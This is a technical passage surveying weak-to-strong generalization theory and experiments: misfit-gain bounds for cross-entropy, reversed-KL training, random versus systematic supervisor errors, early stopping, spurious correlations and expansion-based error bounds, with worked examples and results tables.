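The synthetic experiment follows the one by Charikar and colleagues, but the true answers are probabilities over 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. The student had 100 heads and trained with the reversed divergence. Gain and misfit were almost equal, with more scatter at 100 classes. This is consistent with the error term, which grows with $\sqrt{c/k}$. With $k = 100$ heads, that factor rises from 0.14 at $c = 2$ classes to 1 at $c = 100$.

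In the language experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity (product reviews to classify as positive or negative). The researchers trained only the heads, 100 per student, and repeated each student's training from ten random starting points. Every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor. On all four datasets, misfit rose and test loss fell from Medium to Large to XL. Accuracy did not fall as student size increased on SciQ, CosmosQA or Amazon Polarity.

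In the image experiments, AlexNet supervised two models with DINO representations, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The student with the larger misfit again had the lower loss and was also more accurate.

In these results, misfit and gain rise together, but each dataset has only two or three students and one supervisor. A larger student could have a larger misfit and a lower loss simply because it has better features. Misfit was also consistently larger than the gain on the real datasets, so those results don't satisfy the inequality.

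One possible reason is that 100 heads are too few. The researchers tested this by giving the largest student on each dataset 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads. The excess of misfit over gain shrank as they added heads, except on ImageNet, where they suspect the 1,000 classes dominate the error term. Beyond a certain number, though, extra heads made little difference. More heads give the student more ways to match the supervisor, which lowers the smallest misfit it can reach. The plots show only the difference between misfit and gain, so the excess could have shrunk without the gain growing.

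On ImageNet, the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy was higher than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models. This isn't good evidence for the reversed loss, because Xu and colleagues later got 66.7% from that pair with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Scoring against the best strong model

Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the remaining excess to a failure of realizability. The strong models still had substantial test loss when trained on true labels, so they evidently couldn't represent the truth with a new head alone.

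To test this explanation, they measured both supervisor and student against the predictions of the best strong model, trained on true labels, instead of against the truth. The strong model can represent its own predictions, so this target is realizable by construction. Gain and misfit then matched much more closely across the language and image datasets.

The check supports the idea that a lack of realizability was a large part of the problem. It also suggests that training came reasonably close to the minimum and that 100 heads were enough in practice. But the theorem already implies that the gain is at least the misfit when the answer key is realizable, so the check can't show that misfit measures improvement against the real ground truth.

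The gain measured against the best strong model and the gain measured against the truth can even have opposite signs. Suppose again that the student can't tell two equally common inputs apart, but now the true probabilities of "yes" are 90% and 10%. The supervisor gives 80% and 20%, which is nearly right. The student gives 50% for both, and so does the best strong model. Against the best strong model, the gain is 0.223, exactly equal to the misfit, so the check is satisfied perfectly even though the student has lost all the information in the supervisor's answers. Against the truth, the supervisor's loss is 0.037 and the student's is 0.368, so the gain is −0.331.

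*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* deals with the same problem by adding error terms to the inequality. If the strong ceiling has an average KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the truth, the added error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. As with squared error, this can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, because two terms in the proof can each be as large as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that any model gives. The paper's experiments used $\gamma = 0.001$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would allow each term to reach 141.

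For a student trained on $n$ weak labels, the paper gives further errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, which would improve on the $1/n^{1/4}$ rate for squared error. The proof of this rate has a gap. One step relies on a sum of logarithms being small because a weighted version of it is small, which doesn't follow when some terms are negative. The rest of the argument supports only $1/n^{1/4}$.

### Lower loss does not mean higher accuracy

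The guarantee applies to cross-entropy, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju stress that it guarantees nothing about accuracy. A student can lower its loss by becoming less confident in a few badly wrong answers, even while getting many more answers wrong.

Suppose a supervisor assigns the correct answer a probability of 51% on nine yes-or-no questions and 1% on a tenth. It gets nine right, but its large loss on the tenth raises its average loss to 1.07. A student that assigns the correct answer a probability of 49% on every question has a lower average loss, 0.71, but gets all ten wrong, so it has introduced nine errors and corrected none. This case is extreme, and loss and accuracy usually improve together, but an evaluator who cares about accuracy still has to measure it separately.

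The inequality also doesn't guarantee a large gain. As with squared error, misfit and gain are both zero if the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly, even if it could also represent the truth.

### What the leftover term contains

All these inequalities have the form "gain is at least misfit minus an error", and their usefulness depends on the error. Xu and colleagues derive an exact expression for it by averaging over repeated training of both models, as in their result for squared loss. For yes-or-no questions it gives

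$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-s)\,(\bar\ell-\ell(s))\bigr],$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-odds of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. The leftover term is at most the typical size of $y-s$ multiplied by the typical size of $\bar\ell-\ell(s)$, where "typical size" means the root of the average square. It vanishes if the student's log-odds equal $\bar\ell$ on every input.

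As with squared loss, the formula holds without assuming convexity or realizability, even when the student is worse than its supervisor. In the example with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, subtracting the leftover term of 0.554 from the misfit of 0.223 gives a gain of −0.331, so the formula by itself doesn't predict that a student will improve on its supervisor.

The average over supervisors is also essential. If only one supervisor could have produced the student, $\bar\ell$ is that supervisor's own log-odds, and a student that matches it has copied the supervisor and has zero misfit. For a student that matches $\bar\ell$ to have positive misfit, supervisors must vary between training runs, and the student must not pick up all of that variation.

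Xu and colleagues approximated this average on Amazon Polarity by training five supervisors on separate sets of reviews and averaging their log-probabilities to produce weak labels. Students trained on these labels had lower test losses than students of a single supervisor, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. Larger students of a single supervisor came closer to the students trained on the averaged labels, which fits the theory's claim that larger students are less affected by a supervisor's peculiarities.

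The experiment tests the theory only indirectly, because the theory averages over the supervisors compatible with a particular student, whereas the experiment averages over all five. The five supervisors together had also seen five times as many true labels as a single supervisor, so better results are unsurprising. Larger students did not always do better, and Qwen-14B had a higher loss than Qwen-7B. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very capable student may fit its supervisor too closely and lose some of the misfit that produces the gain.

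They also infer from the identity $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) = \mathrm{CE}(s,w) - H(s)$ that, for a given $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$, a more confident student has a larger misfit and hence a larger guaranteed gain, provided that the leftover term stays the same. This fits the success of the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used. But the leftover term changes with the student's confidence. A student that becomes certain of a wrong answer has zero entropy and a very high loss.

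Their second inequality relates the misfit that ordinary training minimizes, $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, to an improvement in $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,y)$, a loss with the truth as its second argument. For a single standard head that can represent the truth, the projection argument gives this inequality with no leftover term, because the set of log-odds is convex. So ordinary training also has a guarantee, but for a loss that few people use. If the truth is a definite yes or no, that loss is infinite for any model that isn't completely certain of the right answer.

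### Ordinary and reversed training compared

The theorems support using reversed training because it makes the gain predictable. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* argues that it also produces better students. Ordinary training heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to any answer the supervisor rates as plausible, so the student has to spread its probability over all of those answers. Reversed training mainly penalizes the student for giving a high probability to answers the supervisor rates as unlikely. According to the paper, this should let the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and ignore the rest, which may be mostly noise.

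The paper tested this with GPT-2 and Pythia models on two sets of paired chatbot replies, CAI-Harmless and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The model has to pick the reply that people or an AI preferred. The supervisor labeled 4,000 pairs, another 4,000 were used for testing, and each experiment was run with three random seeds.

With GPT-2 models, reversed KL gave a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and dataset. With Pythia models, the reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12, which is about what chance would produce. The paper suggests that Pythia supervisors produce less noise on the wrong answers, so the reversed loss has less to remove. The 12 GPT-2 comparisons also share models and data, which makes them weaker evidence than 12 independent wins.

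These tasks have only two possible answers, so they barely test whether a student benefits from ignoring its supervisor's many minor guesses. The paper acknowledges that reversed training may amplify errors when the supervisor is confidently wrong.

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with reversed cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$, which equals the reversed KL divergence plus the student's entropy. A student free to give any answer minimizes reversed KL by copying the supervisor's probabilities, but minimizes reversed cross-entropy by putting all its probability on the supervisor's top answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem covers only reversed KL.

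The table gives the change in accuracy when Xu and colleagues replaced ordinary cross-entropy with reversed cross-entropy. The language models came from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, and AlexNet supervised the ImageNet students.

| Dataset | Pairs of models | Pairs where reversing helped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | 1 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 6 | 6 | +0.2 to +1.4 |
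| Amazon Polarity | 3 | 2 | 0 to +0.8 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0 | −17 and −12 |

Reversing cross-entropy gave small improvements on some yes-or-no tasks but made performance much worse on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they artificially lowered the supervisor's confidence by pulling every soft label toward 50%. At the most extreme setting, a label of 90% became 50.04%. Students trained with reversed cross-entropy remained accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy became much less accurate. But this procedure never changes which answer the supervisor rates more likely, so it tests whether a student can learn from low-confidence labels without testing whether it can avoid copying the supervisor's errors.

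They also combined the two losses, either in fixed proportions or by reversing the loss only for the labels the supervisor was least confident about. One of these mixtures had the highest accuracy for all 17 pairs of models, including 70.0% for ViT-B/8 on ImageNet. Many of the margins were a few tenths of a point. The researchers also reported the best of four or five settings for each mixture, which favors the mixtures over ordinary cross-entropy.

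The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reversed losses help by ignoring the supervisor's minor guesses, since 1,000 classes leave the most room for such guesses. AlexNet's top answer is often wrong, and its second or third choice may contain useful information that reversed cross-entropy discards. Reversed KL doesn't push the student toward complete certainty as reversed cross-entropy does. With reversed KL and 100 heads, Mulgund and Pabbaraju got more than 64.2% from the same two models, compared with 54.6% for reversed cross-entropy.

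## Random label noise and systematic supervisor error

Disagreement and misfit measure how much a student's predictions differ from the weak labels. Whether those differences count as corrections depends on what kind of errors the labels contain and why the student departed from them.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If its errors are random and the student learns the true rule, the student disagrees on exactly the 20% that the supervisor gets wrong. If the errors follow a rule, such as getting the longest 20% of questions wrong, the student may learn that rule too and never disagree. A student might also copy the supervisor but flip a random 20% of its answers. A fifth of those flips would correct the supervisor's errors, and the rest would introduce new ones.

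| What happens | Disagreement | Corrections | Introduced errors | Student accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, student learns the truth | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% | +20 |
| Learnable errors, student copies them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Student departs from the labels at random | 20% | 4% | 16% | 68% | −12 |

The students in the top and bottom rows disagree with their supervisor equally often, but their accuracies are 32 points apart. Disagreeing at random lowers a student's accuracy whenever the supervisor is right more than half the time, and lowers it more when the supervisor is more accurate.

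Real students probably do some of all three. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions, 12% at random and 8% according to a rule. A student that learns both the truth and the rule, then flips 5% of its answers at random, disagrees with the supervisor on 15.8% of questions. It corrects the supervisor on 11.8% and introduces errors on 4%, so its accuracy is 7.8 points higher.

### Why random errors average out

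Suppose a student treats a group of training questions as alike and gives them all the same answer. If each label in the group independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is 5.8% with five labels and 0.04% with 25. But if the supervisor is wrong about the whole group, all 25 labels agree on the wrong answer, and adding labels only makes the student more confident in it.

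A fixed flip rate is the simplest model of label noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey, also covers errors that depend on the input, labels from sources of unequal reliability, and labels that an adversary picks. A weak supervisor's errors depend on the input. A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same question, so none of its errors are strictly random, but they act like random noise if the student can't find or represent the pattern behind them. The same labels can therefore be noisy for one student and systematically wrong for another, which is why Burns and colleagues argue that researchers must consider a supervisor's errors relative to a particular strong model.

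### Simulated supervisors of equal accuracy

In the SciQ experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal representation of each question. The student used all the features of the representation, while the supervisors that it could imitate perfectly used only the first $k$. These supervisors learned from 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

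The researchers also added random errors to these learnable ones by flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student trained on these noisier labels was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its training labels without correcting any systematic error.

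In a second set of experiments, on several of the language datasets, the researchers started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

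PGR varied widely between these label sets and the real weak labels, although all had the same accuracy, so the supervisor's accuracy alone can't predict the gain. The researchers also warn against using random noise to simulate errors for convenience. Students generalize well from random noise, but human supervisors' mistakes are unlikely to resemble it.

The student's agreement with the labels also changed differently during training depending on the type of error. When the errors came from a real weak model, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, it learned them much faster. When labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training.

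Burns and colleagues added random noise to real weak labels to hide the pattern in their errors, which might help if random noise is harmless and patterns are harmful. The students became worse at reproducing the weak labels, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This fits the 300-feature experiment, since added noise makes a pattern harder to find without removing it.

### Overfitting within one pass through the data

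Overfitting usually means that a model memorizes particular training examples, often after seeing them several times. A student can overfit to weak labels before it has seen any example twice, because it learns the supervisor's pattern of mistakes and applies it to new questions. A held-out set of weak labels doesn't expose the problem, because it contains the same pattern and copying that pattern improves the score.

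Burns and colleagues found that, on the reward-modeling comparisons, the student's true accuracy typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about five points.

The effect was larger on the language tasks. Stopping at the true peak raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop therefore gained only about 5 of the possible 15 points.

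Stopping at the true peak requires true labels, and the researchers call it cheating. Their estimates may also be slightly high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck. But the comparison shows how much accuracy a student had reached and then lost. The confidence loss prevented much of this decline. For large differences in model size, stopping at the true peak instead of the weak-label optimum gained about 15 points with plain fine-tuning and only about five with the confidence loss.

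### Supervisor variance and blind spots

Theorists usually divide a supervisor's error into variance, the part that would change if someone retrained the supervisor on a different sample, and bias, the part that would stay the same. Most proofs that a strong model can outperform its supervisor are about variance. *Discrepancies are Virtue* covers only supervisors whose error is mostly variance and notes that the mechanism may differ when bias dominates.

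*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses random label noise and systematic supervisor error in one model. The supervisor and student are linear regressions on different sets of features, and both learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. The supervisor learns from $N$ true labels, and the student learns from $n$ labels produced by the supervisor.

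A small example illustrates the two parts. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent coin flips equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and let the truth be $y = a + b$. The supervisor has no access to $b$, and by chance it learned a weight of 0.5 on the irrelevant $c$ from its limited training data. It therefore predicts $w = a + 0.5c$, with an average squared error of 1.25. Suppose the student can represent all three components but stops training before it learns the weight on $c$. It then predicts $s = a$, with an error of 1, which is 0.25 lower than the supervisor's. The strong ceiling has no error, so PGR is only 20%. More weak labels can't help, because they contain no information about $b$.

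In general, even if both models train on unlimited data, the student's error exceeds that of the strong ceiling by

$$\tfrac12\left\|\Pi_S\,\Pi_T^{\perp}\,w_*\right\|^2.$$

Here $w_*$ is the true rule, $\Pi_T^{\perp}$ keeps only the part that the supervisor can't represent, and $\Pi_S$ keeps only the part that the student can. The factor of one half appears because the paper uses half the squared error. The penalty measures the part of the true rule that the supervisor can't represent but the student could have learned from true labels.

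The student can do much more about variance. As in Oliveira and Paquette's analysis of early stopping, it can learn the true rule before it learns most of the supervisor's errors, as long as the rule uses only a few features that the student learns early.

Wu and colleagues prove that this helps even if the student has the same architecture as the supervisor. If the variance of the $k$-th most variable feature falls as $k^{-2}$, the supervisor's error shrinks as $N^{-0.5}$, and the error of a student stopped at the best point shrinks as $N^{-0.9}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $N = 10{,}000$ true labels would give errors of 0.01 and 0.00025. PGR approaches 1 as $N$ grows. But the theorem assumes that neither model has a blind spot, so it shows that a student can remove variance but doesn't cover structural gaps.

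*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about variance. When variance dominates the supervisor's error, a suitable student's error always falls faster with more data than the supervisor's, sometimes even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. The paper finds that this can also happen under some conditions when bias is at least as large as variance. A student can therefore remove some bias, which makes sense if the bias comes from how the supervisor was fitted and not from missing information.

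A student's pretraining can supply information that the weak labels lack, but it may have its own biases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models training on weak labels as a weighted mix of the pretrained model's answers and the weak labels. It proves that the result is not a consistent estimate, meaning it need not approach the truth as the amount of data grows. If the pretrained model's answer is two units too high and the weak labels are one unit too high, every weighted average of them is at least one unit too high. If the errors point in opposite directions, some weighting cancels them, but finding it requires knowing the truth.

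### When imitation succeeds and the task fails

An evaluator also cannot detect a blind spot from quantities computed without true labels. Suppose the true label in the example above did not depend on $b$, so that $y = a$. The weak labels, the student, the misfit of 0.25 and the gain would all stay the same, but the student would have no error and PGR would be 100% instead of 20%.

Hara and Hino (2026) prove a similar result for small neural networks in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*. They study ordinary distillation, in which a small student imitates a large teacher, but their argument doesn't depend on which model is larger. The true function contains a hidden factor that the teacher lacks. Strengthening this factor doesn't change the course of training or the student's error against the teacher, but it raises the student's error against the truth. This error rises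 more steeply when the true function is more complex.

In their calculations, the error against the teacher fell from about 0.34 for the smallest students to about 0.09 for large ones. With the strongest hidden factor and the most complex true function, the true error was about 0.27 higher than the error against the teacher, and making the student larger hardly changed this difference.

Hara and Hino contrast this missing factor with the teacher's flaws in older linear models, where its errors are noise or drift around the truth. In those models, a student with a suitable learning rate can outperform the teacher.

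### Spurious correlations

The distinction between variance and systematic error is less clear when the data contain a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can score well by relying on the background, but it will fail on the minority of birds that appear against the other background.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask what happens when the share of such minority examples differs between the supervisor's training data ($\eta_\ell$) and the inputs it labels for the student ($\eta_u$). They analyse a regression problem in which both models can represent the truth, so the supervisor errs only because it has a limited number of noisy labels. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated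 ways and weak labels are plentiful. The gain is then proportional to

$$p - 1 + m\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right],$$

where $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data, $p \ge 2$ measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups lie in it.

If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, every term is positive or zero, so the student always gains. But if the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test, the bracket is $0.01 - 0.09 = -0.08$. The student then loses once $m$ exceeds $12.5(p-1)$, no matter how many weak labels it has.

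This happens because the student averages the supervisor's answers over backgrounds. The supervisor's background-related errors largely cancel over a mix of backgrounds like the one it trained on. Over a different mix, some of the error remains, and the student attributes it to the bird. The supervisor made these errors by chance, and another training sample would have produced different ones, but they are systematic for a student with only one supervisor.

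Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only the final classifier. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as its own unlabeled data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the average gain was positive if the student's data had the same imbalance, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

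Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no information about groups. After ordinary training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes the student less for confidently contradicting a label. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and imbalance. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss on their own tasks. Selecting confident examples may explain part of the difference, because accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues skipped that step.

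### Would a strong enough student copy everything?

A Bayesian argument suggests that weak-to-strong generalization should eventually break down. A Bayesian student would compare two hypotheses about its labels, that they are the truth with 20% flipped at random, or that they come from the supervisor's exact rule, mistakes included. The exact rule predicts every label with certainty, while the random-flip hypothesis gives probability 0.8 to each right label and 0.2 to each wrong one. Each label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the exact rule by about 1.65 on average. Even if the prior odds against that rule are a trillion to one, about 55 labels make the two hypotheses equally likely.

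This conclusion requires the exact rule to be among the student's hypotheses, and a larger model doesn't automatically contain a smaller one. For example, a supervisor might split its probability between "always heads" and "always tails" and pick one at random for each label. Its labels would then be a mixture of heads and tails. A student with only those two hypotheses can't reproduce the mixture, even though it has every hypothesis the supervisor has.

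Even if a supervisor predicts either all heads or all tails, a student needs a half-and-half hypothesis to imitate it, because separate outputs from a language model are independent draws and the student is trained on a mixture of them. If 90% of a supervisor's outputs are good and 10% are bad, a student that can represent the mixture will learn to give bad outputs 10% of the time. A student that can't may learn to give only good outputs, because that fits best among the hypotheses it can represent. This picture is simplified and leaves out how gradient descent chooses between hypotheses.

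The argument fits the near-zero gain that Burns and colleagues found when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, but not their finding that larger students copied fewer errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization eliciting strong capabilities* predicts an "uncanny valley" when a supervisor makes systematic mistakes. Students that are better at learning the supervisor's behaviour would do worse, until one is capable enough to work out how far the supervisor would want it to use its own judgment. No experiment described here shows that recovery.

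Limiting the total influence of the weak labels can prevent complete imitation. If each new label counts for less than the previous one, and the weights add up to a finite total, the odds can never exceed a fixed limit. Halving the weight of every label doesn't set such a limit, because it only doubles the number of labels needed to reach even odds. Early stopping is a crude way to limit the labels' total influence. Both methods require a decision about how much to trust the supervisor.

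### Controls that separate the cases

One control trains the same student on true labels randomly flipped to match the weak labels' accuracy. The difference between the two students shows how much the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) uses this control in medical imaging, where BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, supplies the weak labels. On tissue samples and skin lesions, models trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had AUCs 0.08 to 0.20 lower than models trained on randomly flipped labels. On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, the models trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

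Random noise is therefore not always the easier case. Most findings are absent from most chest X-rays, so randomly flipping labels may have created many false positives. Matching the error rate within each class as well as overall is safer.

One control is a student no stronger than the supervisor, made by training a fresh copy of the supervisor's pretrained model on the weak labels. If this student also outperforms the supervisor, superior knowledge can't be the reason. Wu and colleagues show that removing variance is enough to produce a gain. Subtracting this student's gain from the strong student's gives only a rough estimate of what the stronger model adds, because a model that represents the task with fewer features also removes variance better.

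A researcher can retrain the student with different random seeds and count the questions on which two runs both disagree with the supervisor. In the 80% example, two students that have learned the correct answers both disagree on the same 20% of questions. Two students that each disagree on a random 20% both disagree on only 4%. For the mixed student, which disagrees on 15.8% in one run, the figure is about 11%. This comparison needs no true labels, but it can't prove that the stable disagreements are corrections, since every run may share a mistake from pretraining.

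Retraining the supervisor on different data separates the errors that all supervisors share from the errors that averaging can reduce. Xu and colleagues did this with five supervisors.

Measuring how often the student agrees with the supervisor on fresh inputs, at regular intervals during training, can help distinguish random label noise from systematic error, given an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor's errors are 20% random flips, agreement should level off near 80%, because the student can't predict the flips. If the errors follow a learnable rule, agreement can continue toward 100%. Agreement alone can't show when to stop training, because it rises both while the student is learning the task and while it is learning the supervisor's mistakes. Plotting accuracy on a few trusted labels alongside agreement can show when the student shifts from learning the task to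 learning the mistakes.

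## How neighbouring examples make supervisor errors hard to copy

A student can avoid a supervisor's errors even when those errors aren't random. Suppose a film review has the wrong label, but many similar reviews have the right one. A student that treats similar reviews alike can copy that error only by getting the others wrong too. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan use this idea to derive an upper limit on the student's error.

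### Why models of label noise don't fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan object to treating weak labels as noisy labels, because the input alone determines whether a trained supervisor makes an error. The supervisor may also decline to label some inputs, so the student never trains on examples of that kind.

They illustrate the problem with a bound that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. For yes-or-no questions, if both answers are equally common and the supervisor has the same error rate $\alpha$ on each, the bound on the student's error is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. It comes from comparing the true answer with the probabilities implied by the weak label alone. If $\alpha = 0.2$, the label "positive" implies an 80% chance that the review is positive. When the label is right, the probabilities of the two answers are each off by 0.2, or 0.4 in total. When it is wrong, they are each off by 0.8,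 or 1.6 in total. The bound is the average, $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1.6 = 0.64$.

The bound therefore allows the student to be wrong 64% of the time when its supervisor is wrong 20% of the time. It is larger than $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.75, so it can't show that the student corrects its supervisor's errors. It also counts every unlabeled example as an error, although guessing would get half of them right. The formula doesn't depend on the student, so it has to hold even for a student that copies every label. A bound that shows correction needs an assumption about how the student treats its inputs.

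### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood of an input $x$, written $\mathcal{N}(x)$, is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. For text, these could be all fluent paraphrases of $x$, or all texts whose representations lie within some distance of $x$'s. The theory requires only symmetry, meaning that if $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$.

A student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it gives a different answer to at most a share $\eta$ of the neighbours:

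$$\Pr\bigl(s(x') \ne s(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\bigr) \le \eta.$$

Earlier theories of this kind required $\eta = 0$ on most inputs, meaning that every neighbour gets the same answer as the input. Ordinary networks rarely meet this condition, because a thorough search can usually find a small change to the input that changes the answer. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan require robustness only on average. For example, if the student answers the two inputs differently in 2% of neighbouring pairs, at most 20% of inputs can have more than 10% of their neighbours answered differently.

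Expansion describes how the correctly and wrongly labeled examples connect. Consider only examples with the same true answer, such as negative reviews, and let $R$ be those with right weak labels and $W$ those with wrong ones. For a group $U$ of examples from $R$, let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ be all the neighbours of its members. The data expand by a factor $\kappa$ if

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid W\bigr) > \kappa \,\Pr(U \mid R)$$

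for every relevant group $U$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $R$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, a group containing 90% of the correctly labeled reviews must have neighbours among at least 72% of the wrongly labeled ones. The relevant groups are those on which some possible student is both right and robust. This restriction matters because no realistic dataset would expand for every conceivable group.

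When $\eta$ is above zero, the condition must be somewhat stronger. A group might reach many wrongly labelled examples only through a few improbable paraphrases, and the student might be inconsistent on those. The neighbourhood must therefore stay large even if we remove any links that together carry up to a share $\eta$ of the total probability.

### The bound and its proof

Let $c$ again be the share of the supervisor's errors that the student corrects and $\gamma$ the share of its right answers that the student spoils, now within one true class. Suppose for simplicity that the student is perfectly robust. It is right on a share $1-\gamma$ of $R$. By expansion, those examples have neighbours among at least a share $\kappa(1-\gamma)$ of $W$. The student gives these neighbours the same answer, and that answer is right for them too, because the whole class has one true answer. So

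$$c \ge \kappa(1-\gamma).$$

A student that keeps most of the right labels therefore has to correct many of the wrong ones.

To turn this into a bound on the student's error $L_s$, recall that on yes-or-no questions the gain is $C-I$ and disagreement is $D = C+I$, so the gain is $2C-D$. Here $C = \alpha c$, which makes the student's error $\alpha + D - 2\alpha c$. Substituting the smallest $c$ that expansion allows gives

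$$L_s \le \frac{(\alpha + D)(1-\alpha+\kappa\alpha) - 2\kappa\alpha}{1-\alpha-\kappa\alpha}.$$

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 negative reviews, so $\alpha = 0.2$, and the student disagrees with the weak labels on 18% of the reviews. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the formula gives a student error of at most $(0.38 \times 0.96 - 0.32)/0.64 = 0.07$. In this worst case, the student gets 25 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews wrong. It keeps 96.9% of the correct labels, so it must correct at least $0.8 \times 96.9\% = 77.5\%$ of the wrong ones, or 155. The 155 corrections and 25 new errors account for all 180 disagreements, and the student is left with $45 + 25 = 70$ errors. Without expansion, the same figures would guarantee only that the student's error is at most $\alpha + D$, or 38%.

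The paper's main theorem is a simpler and looser version that includes inputs on which the student isn't robust:

$$L_s \le D + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32\kappa\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Pr(\text{not robust}).$$

It applies when $q$ and the student's disagreement are small enough. For a perfectly robust student in the example, it gives 14%, still below the supervisor's 20%.

Unlike the projection theorem for squared error, this bound improves as disagreement falls. Expansion already guarantees a minimum number of corrections, so any disagreement beyond that may be errors the student introduced. In the example, a student that keeps all 800 right labels has to correct at least 160 wrong ones, so disagreement can't fall below 16%. At that level, the student's error is at most 4%. The bound no longer guarantees a gain once disagreement reaches about 27%.

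If $\kappa = 1$, the bound becomes $(D-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, which is exactly the student's error when the supervisor's errors are random flips. Blum and Mitchell derived the same formula in 1998 for two models that see different parts of each input, when those parts are independent given the true answer. The supervisor's errors are then random with respect to the part the student sees.

The assumption excludes students that can copy their supervisor perfectly. The conference version of the paper includes a proof that, when $\eta = 0$, expansion fails if any possible student reproduces all the weak labels. Such a student gives different answers to a wrongly labeled example and its correctly labeled neighbours, so it isn't robust at any of them. The examples on which it is both right and robust therefore have no wrongly labeled neighbours, so $\kappa$ is zero.

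This restricts how the theorem applies to the standard experiments, because a large model that is free to change all its weights can probably reproduce a small supervisor's labels. For the theorem to apply, "possible students" would have to mean only those that training is likely to produce, not every setting of the weights. The paper also notes that a more flexible student may fit the weak labels better, which lowers $D$, but may also reduce $\kappa$ by making the errors easier to copy.

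### A supervisor that knows two words

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested the idea on IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative. Their supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels only 6% of the reviews.

They trained two linear classifiers on these labels. One used word counts as inputs, and the other used representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent on test reviews.

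| Reviews | Share of test set | Supervisor | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled | 4% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labeled | 2% | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, unlabeled | 46% | – | 100 | 85.8 |
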